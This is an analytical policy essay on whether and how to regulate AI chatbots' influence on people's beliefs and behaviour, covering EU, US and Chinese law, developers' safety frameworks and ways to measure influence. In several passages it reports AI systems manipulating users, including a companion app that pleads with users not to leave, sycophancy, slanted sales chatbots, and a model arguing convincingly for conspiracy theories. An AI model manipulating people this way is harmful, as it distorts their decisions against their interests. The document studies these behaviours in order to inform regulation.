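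The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms and search engines. Article 25 bans interface designs that deceive or manipulate users, often called dark patterns. Articles 34 and 35 require services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public debate, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. This duty covers a service's design as well as its content. In 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok because it suspected that a rewards scheme in the TikTok Lite app was addictive.

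This is the nearest thing in EU legislation to a general duty to examine influence on a whole population. It has two limitations here. A companion app in which one person talks to one character may not be an online platform at all, and few such apps are likely to have 45 million users in the EU. The DSA also leaves large services considerable freedom in how they assess a risk. They must consider the effects of their design, but the Act does not prescribe a measure of how far users' beliefs or behaviour have moved from a baseline. (Very large services must also undergo independent audits, which raise separate questions about who checks what.)

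Product safety law can cover harm to mental health, but it works best with concrete and immediate risks such as anxiety or poor sleep. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues that slow changes in behaviour do not fit the way authorities enforce the law.

As a further safeguard, the AI Act's transparency rules require chatbots to make clear that users are talking to a machine. This disclosure helps against impersonation, but the bookshop's customers would not have learned from it that the chatbot was being used to benefit the publishers of certain titles.

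The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could extend consumer protection to more kinds of manipulative design. In April 2026, Kommerskollegium welcomed the plan as a sign that the EU was taking behavioural influence more seriously, but expected the law to focus on individual consumers' autonomy and do little about effects that build up across society.

### The Code of Practice

The rules discussed so far apply mainly to products. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Every signatory must analyse the risk of harmful manipulation, along with three risks familiar from other safety policies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control over a model.

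The Code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It focuses on models that could be used on large populations or on people who make high-stakes decisions, and emphasises long conversations in which people do not notice the influence. Before releasing a model, developers that have signed the Code must gather evidence about manipulation and each of the other risks, including from evaluations of the model. They must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept.

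OpenAI's response suggests that this duty is still quite weak in practice. In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The framework sets out three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, with a description and examples for every tier. Its part on harmful manipulation is a single paragraph that contains no tiers and describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it says it is still in the early stages of developing a method.

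OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with manipulation than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on fake accounts, audiences and coordination that can't be observed by testing the model alone. But it is a less convincing reason for having no thresholds at all. The trials described earlier measured how far models moved opinions, petition signatures and donations, and researchers could run the same experiments on an unreleased model. Uncertainty isn't a sufficient explanation either, since OpenAI published its tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory.

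OpenAI's definition is also narrower than the Code's, emphasising influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The same document defines severe harm to include, for example, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The pleading companion app is not a coordinated campaign, and its damage would be spread over many evenings and users.

### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States and China

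American states have instead regulated products that people already use. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for users the operator knows are minors, including reminders to take a break.

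From July 2027, SB 243 requires chatbot operators to report each year how many times they have referred users to crisis services, and to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. These figures could be useful, but they describe the state of the users rather than the influence of the chatbot. An app with many referrals might be making people worse, or it might be attracting people who were already in crisis and helping them. Telling these apart requires a baseline, which the law does not demand. Early versions of the bill would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and required regular third-party audits, but California's legislators removed both provisions before passing it.

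In the United States, lawsuits cover some of what legislation does not. Kommerskollegium observes that consumer-protection cases brought by states, along with large civil actions, increasingly act as a check on designs that allegedly addict or harm young people. Lawsuits can force a company to disclose what it knows about its users, but they can't reveal measurements the company never made, and they usually come after the damage.

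Of the rules in this section, China's proposed ones come closest to addressing the companion app. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. Under the draft, providers may not design these services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. Emotional companions must also offer an easy way to leave and must not obstruct users who want to go, so the app that begs people to stay would clearly have trouble complying.

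The draft also requires providers to be able to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene when they find extreme emotions or addiction. This is a duty to measure something close to influence, which neither the EU's ban nor the American companion laws impose. But a provider could find that a user is dependent without learning whether its chatbot caused the dependence. The duty also intrudes on privacy, because companies must monitor the feelings of people who may be confiding in a chatbot because they have no one else to talk to. As Kommerskollegium stresses, China regulates influence as part of a system of state control over information, which makes it a poor model for democracies.

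### What the developers have promised

The leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which commit them to testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. The developers disagree about whether these frameworks should cover manipulation.

Google DeepMind has the most explicit commitment. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1, published in April 2026. A model reaches the threshold if its conversations with people can consistently produce large changes in what they think and do in specified high-stakes situations. The change must also be reasonably expected to result in additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

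This definition is useful because it covers beliefs as well as behaviour, concerns changes in people, and comes with tests. DeepMind commits to checking how close a model is to each threshold before the model's first external release, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its manipulation research is the basis for the tests it ran on Gemini 3 Pro.

But the threshold is also very high. Version 3.1 introduced a lower kind of threshold for risks that are significant but not severe. DeepMind set one for weapons and another for models that might evade human control, but none for manipulation. A model could therefore be good at manipulating people into bad financial decisions and still fall below every manipulation threshold in the framework if the expected harm was not severe enough. DeepMind would then treat the risk as acceptable under the framework, although other Google policies might apply.

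The framework also classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines in terms of "threat actors" who exploit a model's capabilities. That definition covers a fraudster or a foreign intelligence agency, but not sycophancy, a model's default political lean, or a companion app that pleads with users as a result of its training, because in those cases the influence comes from the product's normal operation and there is no attacker. DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

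OpenAI moved in the opposite direction when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version had tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on the revision, the most serious level of persuasion risk was the ability to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

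OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit the criteria. This is understandable, since persuasion is as old as speech, so the risk is arguably not new, and its effects are seldom instantaneous. But a rule that requires harm to be sudden or irreversible will exclude nearly every gradual harm, however large. The measurability criterion should now be less of an obstacle, because researchers have since measured persuasion in trials with tens of thousands of people.

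Outside experts disagreed about the change. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. Thezvi accepts that some aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but says OpenAI is still responsible. In the same Fortune article, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler criticised OpenAI for also dropping the framework's requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models, which are versions given extra training for a particular purpose. This matters for influence too, because Hackenburg's team made small open models considerably more persuasive by training them to persuade.

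OpenAI has since returned harmful manipulation to its published list of risks, but only in the document it wrote to satisfy regulators. The Preparedness Framework, which the company describes as the foundation of its own approach, may soon change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical level of cyber capability. At the start of September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

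Anthropic has given a different reason for leaving persuasion out. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said the capability was not well enough understood to include in the company's commitments. Anthropic has since revised the policy. The argument was fair when there were few good trials, but it risks becoming circular, because companies that set no thresholds have less reason to do the work that would improve their understanding.

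### How large is the gap?

Kommerskollegium argues that the most important influence breaks no rule. AI products affect people through recommendations, rankings, personalisation and generated text. Each effect on each person may be small and legal, but repeated across millions of people, these effects could change what a society knows, how its members interpret information and what they buy. EU law mostly applies where there is an identifiable victim, a defective product or illegal content, and this influence may involve none of them. No authority has a clear mandate to deal with it either, because some regulators handle products, others handle platforms, and nobody is responsible for the combined result.

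The report compares this with the history of chemical regulation. Early laws dealt with particular substances and hazards. They coped badly with repeated exposure to many chemicals at once, and the EU eventually adopted a broader system, REACH, to deal with the total risk. The comparison is helpful, but regulators can measure the concentration of a chemical in blood or water, and nobody has an equivalent measure for the influence of chatbots on a population. Kommerskollegium also concedes that evidence for the market effects it fears is limited.

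The report's case is weaker for chatbots than for social media. Much of its evidence comes from social media, including an experiment that tested the effect of voting messages on 61 million Facebook users. It is also out of date in describing language models as giving everyone broadly similar answers, with no personalisation. Deployers now give chatbots information about individual users, and a matching profile was enough to make models noticeably more sycophantic. The report also goes too far in claiming that the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models do not address behavioural influence on users. The Code of Practice makes harmful manipulation one of the four risks that signatories must analyse, although OpenAI's response to this duty is thin.

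The law also covers cumulative harm better than the report suggests, at least when the harm is to one person. The Commission considers repeated actions, lasting effects and psychological harm that develops slowly. The ban could therefore apply to a companion app that harms a user over a year, even if no single message did much damage.

The AI Act's ban probably does not cover harm that is significant only when added up across many people. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant to whether harm is significant, but it adds that the effects on individuals must be material and significant "in each case". Suppose that a slight slant in a bank's chatbot costs each of 500,000 borrowers €40. The total is €20 million, but no borrower has suffered significant harm. Consumer law might apply if the slant was misleading. It is unclear whether any rule would apply if the chatbot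 had only described one loan a little more warmly than another, without deceiving or pressuring anyone.

Kommerskollegium has identified a real gap, though a narrower one than its report implies. People often use "gap" to mean three different things: the absence of any rule, a rule with no requirement to measure compliance, and measurement that covers only extreme cases.

| Rule or policy | Influence it covers | Who must measure influence? |
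|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Nobody |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading or aggressive commercial practices | Nobody |
| Digital Services Act | Manipulative design; systemic risks on very large services | Very large services assess risks, with no set measure of influence |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale manipulation using the most capable models | Developers that have signed |
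| New York and California companion laws | Responses to suicide risk; reminders that the companion is an AI | Nobody, though California requires a count of crisis referrals |
| China's draft measures (2025) | Dependence, addictive design, obstacles to leaving | Providers assess users' dependence |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse with harm at severe scale | The company itself |
| OpenAI | Influence operations and coordinated campaigns | The company itself, mainly by monitoring after release |

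The clearest example of influence that no rule covers is a small, honest and consistent lean on a political question, like the default leanings that Pradhan and colleagues found. If a popular chatbot leaned the same way with 50 million people, it could affect a close referendum. But it would be hard to call any single conversation manipulative, and harder to find a significant harm to any one user. Nobody is selling anything, so consumer law does not apply. The DSA's rules on systemic risk might apply, but only if the service fell within the DSA and was large enough. It is hard to say whether this kind of influence should be regulated, since a newspaper with an editorial line fits the same description.

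**A rule without measurement.** This gap affects far more of the cases that people worry about. Existing European law can cover commercial manipulation, the exploitation of children and emotional dependence on companion apps. But the AI Act's ban depends on what people would otherwise have decided and whether harm was likely, and it leaves regulators to work out both. User complaints will not provide the missing evidence, since few of the bookshop chatbot's customers noticed any bias. In principle, a company could breach the ban for years without anyone, including its own staff, having the evidence to show it.

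The Code of Practice and DeepMind's framework involve tests for manipulation, but the tests are meant to identify models that could affect large populations or cause severe harm. Passing them does not show that a model is harmless in a loan application or a late-night conversation. These policies also apply to developers, not deployers, so a bank can take a model that passed every test and tell it to sell six-year loans.

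This last gap may be the easiest to narrow. A developer that runs trials to see whether a model is dangerously manipulative already has participants, scenarios and a baseline. It could publish the smaller effects it finds, and test the model under the kinds of instructions that banks and companion apps use. The pleading app's developers trained it on the length of its conversations, so they probably know how many minutes the pleas add. They could also track how those users sleep.

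## Whether influence should be regulated

Few people defend using chatbots to sell loans with false claims. It is harder to decide whether to regulate influence that is accurate, well meant or too slight for any one user to complain about. Supporters of regulation consider this influence a new kind of power over how people think, while opponents regard it as ordinary persuasion and worry about how governments would use the authority to police it.

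A hypothetical health chatbot is a useful test of both views because most doctors would share its aim. A public health service runs the chatbot and has instructed it to encourage flu vaccination. Maria, who is 67, asks it about a cough and mentions that she avoids the vaccine because it made her sister ill. The chatbot could explain that the injected vaccine cannot cause flu, though it may leave her feverish for a day or two. But it also has a record of an earlier conversation in which she said her husband had died of pneumonia, and it could ask how her grandchildren would cope with losing her too. The question might be more persuasive than the explanation, and vaccination would probably be good for her.

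### Freedom of thought

Many supporters of regulation start from the idea that people have a right to form their own opinions. *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability* (2025), a law article, argues that this right should include protection from covert digital influence. CFG's *Why we turn to AI systems* bases the right on Article 10 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom of thought. On this reading, people have a right both to hold opinions and not to have them illegitimately altered. Someone who mistakes a slanted answer for a neutral one has no reason to discount it, as they could discount a pitch from a salesperson they know wants a sale.

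An obvious objection is that unnoticed influence is common. Supermarkets choose their music and put profitable brands at eye level, and few people think this violates freedom of thought. CFG accepts that outside influence is part of how people develop, and proposes a narrower test. Influence is acceptable if people can in principle notice it, judge it against their own goals and contest it, and if the company does not exploit its superior knowledge of their weaknesses in ways that bypass deliberation.

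Maria would notice the question about her grandchildren, so her protection comes from the rule against exploiting weaknesses. The first part of the test is weak in practice because a chatbot could pass it while making more claims than anyone has time to check.

Human rights law also treats freedom of thought as absolute, so a government cannot limit it to protect public health, as it can limit speech. Absolute protection makes sense against brainwashing, but if it covered every slanted answer, it would also make the health service's posters illegal. CFG acknowledges that courts have not yet turned the principle into a standard they can enforce against manipulation, and that these Charter rights do not directly bind companies. Freedom of thought is therefore a good reason to have some rules, but legislators would still have to decide where unacceptable influence begins.

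### What companies know and users don't

A chatbot company can compare millions of conversations and test which replies work. Its users cannot see the system prompt, the training or the test results. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine when such an advantage hurts consumers. In the model, a platform offers products to a user who learns only gradually how good they are. Some products are "glossy": they look better than they are, and AI helps the platform identify them. If the gloss wears off quickly, AI leaves users better off. If it lasts, the platform can profit by offering glossy, low-quality products, leaving users worse off. The problem gets worse with more products.

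This result is theoretical, but it suggests looking for problems where people are slow to discover that they chose badly. A reader can tell by the second chapter that a novel is disappointing, but a borrower may believe for years that a six-year loan was a good choice, because the monthly payments are low and the borrower never sees what the three-year loan would have cost.

Opponents of regulation can point out that doctors and mechanics also know more than their customers, and nobody bans their advice. Chatbots may even reduce the imbalance, since a customer can paste the bank's offer into a rival assistant and ask what is wrong with it. However, a second opinion only helps people who suspect they need one, and few of the bookshop chatbot's customers did.

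Personal data may also matter less than people fear, because in the trials it added little to the effect of a long conversation. Hidden instructions and training are probably the bigger problem, and companies could disclose those without revealing any customer's data.

Companies also hold most of the evidence about harm. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that social media platforms exploit this in court by calling the published research inconclusive while withholding the data that could settle the matter. CFG wants the law to guarantee independent researchers access to AI companies' data before the same thing happens with chatbots.

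### Harm that nobody can sue over

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, a paper on EU law, distinguishes harm to one person from collective harm, which is the sum of such harms across a group. Smuha adds societal harm, which damages an interest that everyone shares, such as fair elections. (What Kommerskollegium calls collective risk is closer to Smuha's societal harm.)

One of Smuha's examples is a campaign that uses personal data to manipulate voters. Data protection law gives each voter rights over their own data, but Smuha identifies three obstacles to relying on those rights. Voters may not know they were manipulated, or may be unable to prove it, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. The harm to each voter may be too small to justify the cost of a case, like the €40 that a slanted chatbot might cost each of a bank's borrowers. And voters may have consented to the use of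 their data in return for a service they like, even though people who never used the service also have to live under the government that the campaign helped to elect.

The harm in this argument is hard to identify. Election campaigns exist to change results, and voters who change their minds after hearing accurate arguments have harmed nobody. Society as a whole has an interest in how voters make up their minds rather than in which side wins, but damage to their decision-making is hard to observe.

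Smuha accepts this but still thinks environmental law is a useful guide. EU law requires an impact assessment before large projects go ahead, with a chance for the public to comment. A European agency publishes independent information about the environment, and anyone can request environmental information from public authorities without showing they have been harmed. Smuha proposes similar arrangements for AI, including public impact assessments and an agency to monitor AI's effects on society. The agency could measure something as abstract as democracy by dividing it into more concrete parts, as existing indices do for the rule of law.

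### The comparison with medicines and financial products

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it must show in trials that the medicine works and is acceptably safe. The rules for investments are looser, but in the EU a firm that designs one must decide which customers it suits and consider how they could lose money. But a company can release a chatbot that gives medical and financial advice to millions of people without showing how it affects them. Companies also constantly run experiments to find which designs keep people using a product. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a policy article from before the Act was final, argues that these experiments should meet the standards of consent and ethical oversight that apply to medical research.

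The comparison with medicines works well for products with a narrow purpose. A debt-advice chatbot should leave people with less debt, and a trial could show whether it does. The comparison works badly for general-purpose chatbots, for three reasons. First, a pill has a fixed composition and an approved use, whereas a deployer can quickly change a chatbot's behaviour by rewriting the system prompt, and users can ask it about anything. Second, doctors broadly agree that fewer heart attacks are good, but there is no comparable agreement about what voters should think of electoral reform. Third, democracies do not generally make people submit books or speeches to an official before publication, because that amounts to censorship. Drug trials are therefore a better model than drug licensing, because a company could test a chatbot's effects without needing permission to release it.

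### Speech and the power to judge it

People persuade each other in sermons, adverts, campaigns and arguments over dinner. The US Constitution protects most of this, including some lies. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. American courts allow more regulation of misleading advertising than of political argument, so a rule about loan chatbots would be much easier to defend in court than one about chatbots that discuss elections.

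It is unclear how far this protection extends to chatbots. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a companion chatbot's output as speech. But even if companies have no right to speak through a chatbot, users have an interest in receiving the information they ask for.

CFG answers that arguments about free speech distract from the design of the product. Legislators can regulate what a company trains its system to maximise, or whether the system obstructs people who want to leave, without judging any opinion. This is a good answer for social media, where legislators can separate the recommendation system from the posts it recommends. It is less convincing for chatbots, because the product is the text. A rule against emotional appeals regulates design, but it also limits what a chatbot can say about vaccination or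 war.

Opponents also fear the regulator. An official who can punish manipulative arguments about vaccination could target either side, and a new government could change which side the official pursues. CFG, which favours regulation, acknowledges legitimate concerns that platforms' decisions about lawful but harmful content could be inconsistent or ideological. A state regulator would have more power than a platform and would be harder to escape.

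Leaving chatbots unregulated, however, leaves this power over opinion with the few companies that train the most popular models and the deployers that write the models' instructions. Critics can answer a newspaper's editorial line because anyone can read it, but a chatbot's slant is spread across private conversations, and users may be unable to see it even in their own. This reply is persuasive, but it supports making influence visible more than prohibiting it.

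Vague rules also discourage useful advice. If a health service could face a large fine for "manipulation", its lawyers might tell it to stop recommending anything. Maria would then get a list of considerations for and against vaccination, as though doctors were evenly divided. The effect would be worse for someone with chest pains who wanted to wait until morning, because they need a chatbot that insists they call an ambulance. *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability*, which supports regulation, also criticises the AI Act's imprecise definitions and asks for clearer ones. Specific rules, such as a ban on inventing deadlines, would do less to discourage good advice, but companies could get around them more easily.

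### Leaving it to the courts

Fraud, consumer protection and product liability law already covers many of the worst cases, and courts are starting to apply it. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Calvert (2026) expects the lawsuit to give other plaintiffs a model for their own cases, whether or not Florida wins. In March 2026, according to CFG, a US jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive platforms, the first verdict of its kind, though appeals are pending. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants American courts to hold AI companies responsible for harm in the same way.

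Relying on courts has advantages, because a court deals with something that has happened to a particular person and hears evidence from both sides, whereas a legislator has to guess which harms a new technology will cause. But a lawsuit requires someone who knows they were harmed and has enough at stake to sue, so Smuha's obstacles apply here too. The parents of a child who died may be able to sue, though they will depend heavily on the company's records. A borrower who lost €40 will not sue, and neither will Maria, who may be glad she had the vaccine. Existing law therefore works well for severe harm to individuals but poorly for slight or widely shared harm. Calvert also thinks that Florida's lawsuit shows legislators which alleged problems they might prohibit, so litigation may lead to new laws instead of making them unnecessary.

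### When AI persuasion does good

Restricting persuasion would also sacrifice some of its benefits. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence chosen for each person, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief fell somewhat even among people with deeply entrenched views, and belief in other conspiracy theories fell as well.

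The journal *Science* later published an expression of concern about the paper. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers had found errors in the public dataset and had applied their screening criteria inconsistently. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, which cover 2,044 believers and show the same effect of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. ADL's *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* extends the finding to beliefs that often involve prejudice.

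These results show that AI persuasion can do good, but the same method can also do harm. In a later paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. Ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily and almost as effectively. In both experiments, participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as making better arguments than the one that debunked it, and as no more biased.

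When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Those arguments raised belief in the conspiracies by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while debunking remained about as effective. GPT-5.2, a newer model, refused to promote the theories almost every time.

The benefits of AI persuasion are thus a reason to protect accurate persuasion, but they do not require companies to tolerate inaccurate persuasion. An accuracy rule seems to hinder good persuasion very little, at least for these theories, about 91% of which the researchers' automated checker classified as false. The rule would be much harder to apply to electoral reform, where people disagree about which facts matter. It also would not protect Maria from the question about her grandchildren, because the question contains no claim to check.

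### Options short of a ban

Several policies would limit AI influence without prohibiting persuasion. The least burdensome is **disclosure**. New York's 2025 companion law, the first of its kind in any state according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*, requires chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human. These reminders may prevent some confusion and attachment, but they probably do little against persuasion. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that an AI's arguments also persuaded people who thought they were talking to a human. This suggests that disclosure would not weaken the arguments much.

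Disclosing the goal would be more useful. The health assistant could tell Maria that the health service wants more people to have the flu vaccine and has asked it to encourage them. That would end the covert promotion but still allow the question about her grandchildren. The direct drawbacks are one more line of text and fewer vaccinations if the disclosure puts people off. However, companies can only disclose goals they know about, and a default political lean may surprise the developer as much as the user.

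**A duty of loyalty** would go further by requiring companies to put their users' interests first. Doctors and lawyers already owe similar duties to their patients and clients, and the legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed comparable ones for companies that hold people's data. The duty would stop the bank's chatbot from recommending a loan because that loan earns the bank more interest. It would also stop a vaccine manufacturer from paying the health assistant to recommend its product over one that suited Maria better.

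The main difficulty is deciding what a user's interests are. For Maria, the duty would probably allow a recommendation based on the evidence but rule out frightening her with her husband's death. It would be harder to apply to her healthy 25-year-old neighbour, who may gain little from the vaccine herself but could help to protect older people nearby. A loyal adviser would have to tell her this, even if fewer young people then had the vaccine. Companies could face many lawsuits over judgements like this, so they might give blander advice. It is also unclear what loyalty to one user would mean for political questions, in which everyone else has a stake too.

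The conflict is greater if the health service also wants Maria to join a trial of a new vaccine. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* calls for a ban on using persuasive AI to obtain consent for biomedical research. A ban is easier to justify in research than in routine care because people who join a trial accept risks largely for the benefit of others.

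**Limits on training data** are the most unusual proposal. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Skladany argues that lawmakers should ban research on behavioural economics and neuroscience from AI training data, so that models don't learn from it about loss aversion, herd behaviour and other weaknesses that a persuader can exploit. To enforce the ban, companies could document their data filtering and submit random samples for inspection, and governments could reward hackers who get a model to reveal forbidden knowledge. Skladany argues that removing information before training is easier than blocking every harmful reply afterwards.

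This probably would not prevent much manipulation. Novels, adverts and ordinary conversations are full of guilt, flattery and false urgency, so a model can learn these tactics without a textbook. Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate from simulated users' ratings. In the large UK trials, supplying facts was the most persuasive strategy. Skladany concedes that AI might eventually discover human weaknesses by itself.

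Such filtering would have considerable drawbacks. A model that had never read about loss aversion would be worse at explaining to a gambler why it is so hard to stop. Skladany cites China's success in removing discussion of the Tiananmen Square protests from its internet as evidence that filtering works, but opponents of regulation fear exactly that kind of power. Even after filtering, the health assistant could ask about Maria's grandchildren, because it would have learned from family stories that the question hurts. Skladany would allow exceptions for medical and public health research, though an assistant that talks to patients might not qualify.

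**Special protection for children** has the widest political appeal, since few people believe that a 12-year-old should have to resist a trained persuader alone. New York went much further than its reminders in October 2026, when its governor signed a law that restricts 12 kinds of companion-chatbot features for under-18s. These include simulated emotions, flattery and personal opinions, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when young users leave, as the pleading companion app does. The state's attorney general can bring cases on behalf of harmed users, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, so children would not have to bring their own.

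But these protections can also block good advice. The New York State Senate bill covers emotional appeals and the use of anything a child said about their health more than 12 hours earlier. Suppose Maria's 15-year-old grandson told the health assistant last week that he has asthma, which makes flu more dangerous. If the law applied to the assistant, the assistant could give him general facts about the vaccine but could not mention his asthma. Brinsa thinks the law can apply to general-purpose assistants, and that companies will have to treat every user as a child until they have established that the user is an adult.

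In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the technology think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) opposes age verification, content restrictions and outright bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states could produce a confusing patchwork of laws. None of these measures would help Maria, because the law would treat her as an adult able to look after herself.

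### A duty to measure and publish

Legislators could also require large developers and deployers to measure how their chatbots change people's beliefs and behaviour, and to publish the results, while leaving them free to persuade. This is close to Smuha's public impact assessments. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) explains why the law would have to impose this duty. Belli co-founded a machine learning ethics team at Twitter when social media companies had begun to give outside researchers access to internal data. American law did not require this, so the companies could withdraw access at any time.

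Publication would let customers, journalists, competitors and courts respond to the influence a company reported, though it would not stop any influence directly. For example, a bookshop would face pressure to explain itself if it had to report that its chatbot nearly tripled the share of customers choosing sponsored titles. The duty to publish would also partly address the worry about state power, because a regulator would not have to decide which opinions were acceptable. But someone would still have to choose the topics to measure, and a government could embarrass companies by choosing topics that suited it.

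The duty would have other drawbacks. Trials are expensive, so it would suit large companies better than small ones. Participants should give consent, but people who know that a study is about persuasion may be more guarded. Published results could help propagandists choose the most persuasive model. In the United States, companies might argue that the duty forces them to speak about controversial subjects. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they handled categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation.

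These costs seem acceptable for products with millions of users. Better information would also help with every other option, since it is hard to enforce a duty of loyalty, or to tell which protections children need, without knowing how a chatbot affects its users. If measurement revealed serious harm, legislators could still add a ban, with better evidence to support it.

For the health assistant, the service could randomly offer some patients the chatbot and others a leaflet, then publish how many in each group had the vaccine. Suppose the chatbot raised the vaccination rate by 6 percentage points. That increase could come from patients learning that the vaccine does not cause flu or from patients being too frightened to refuse, so the service would also have to report what the chatbot said to them and what they now believe.

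## What an influence audit would measure

Companies can only publish figures on their influence if auditors agree on what to count, and a common objection is that manipulation is too vague to count. In *Regulating AI*, Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023) criticised a draft of the EU's AI Act for prohibiting manipulative techniques without defining them. The Commission's later guidelines help, but careful readers could still disagree about whether a loan chatbot is being manipulative if it mentions the customer's daughter.

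Zhong and colleagues proposed a list of eight techniques. Three are subliminal and five exploit mental shortcuts, such as people's tendency to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. Two auditors can use the list to check the same transcript and compare their counts. But a listed technique may not work. In a 1957 experiment, a cinema flashed "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen and sales supposedly rose, but other researchers have often challenged the result. An auditor who caught a cinema doing this would have evidence of attempted manipulation, but not of whether it increased sales.

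Auditors can avoid much of the argument about definitions by measuring attempts to influence people separately from the effects. They can count how often a system uses particular techniques and measure how much people's beliefs and behaviour change after they use it.

### Propensity and efficacy

Propensity is how often a system uses the techniques on a list:

*propensity = replies containing at least one listed technique ÷ all replies*

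Akbulut and colleagues counted the eight cues described earlier, which include appeals to guilt and false urgency. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it was only given a side to argue for. An audit should state whether it is counting replies or conversations, because the rates can differ widely. If cues were spread randomly across replies at the 8.8% rate, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one.

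An audit's result also depends on its list of cues. Zhong and colleagues describe a recommendation system that shows a mildly prejudiced user increasingly extreme posts until those views seem normal. The posts might contain none of the eight cues, so an auditor who checked them one at a time could find nothing wrong.

Efficacy is how much people change:

*efficacy = mean outcome with the system − mean outcome at baseline*

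The outcome can be a rating from 0 to 100, an amount of money or a yes-or-no choice. Suppose a bank randomly assigns customers to read its leaflet or talk to its chatbot, and 20% of the leaflet group and 23% of the chatbot group choose a six-year car loan. The chatbot's efficacy is then 3 percentage points. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios instead, which are harder to interpret. The odds ratio here is about 1.2, but a rise from 1% to 1.2% would give about the same ratio. An audit should therefore publish the percentages as well.

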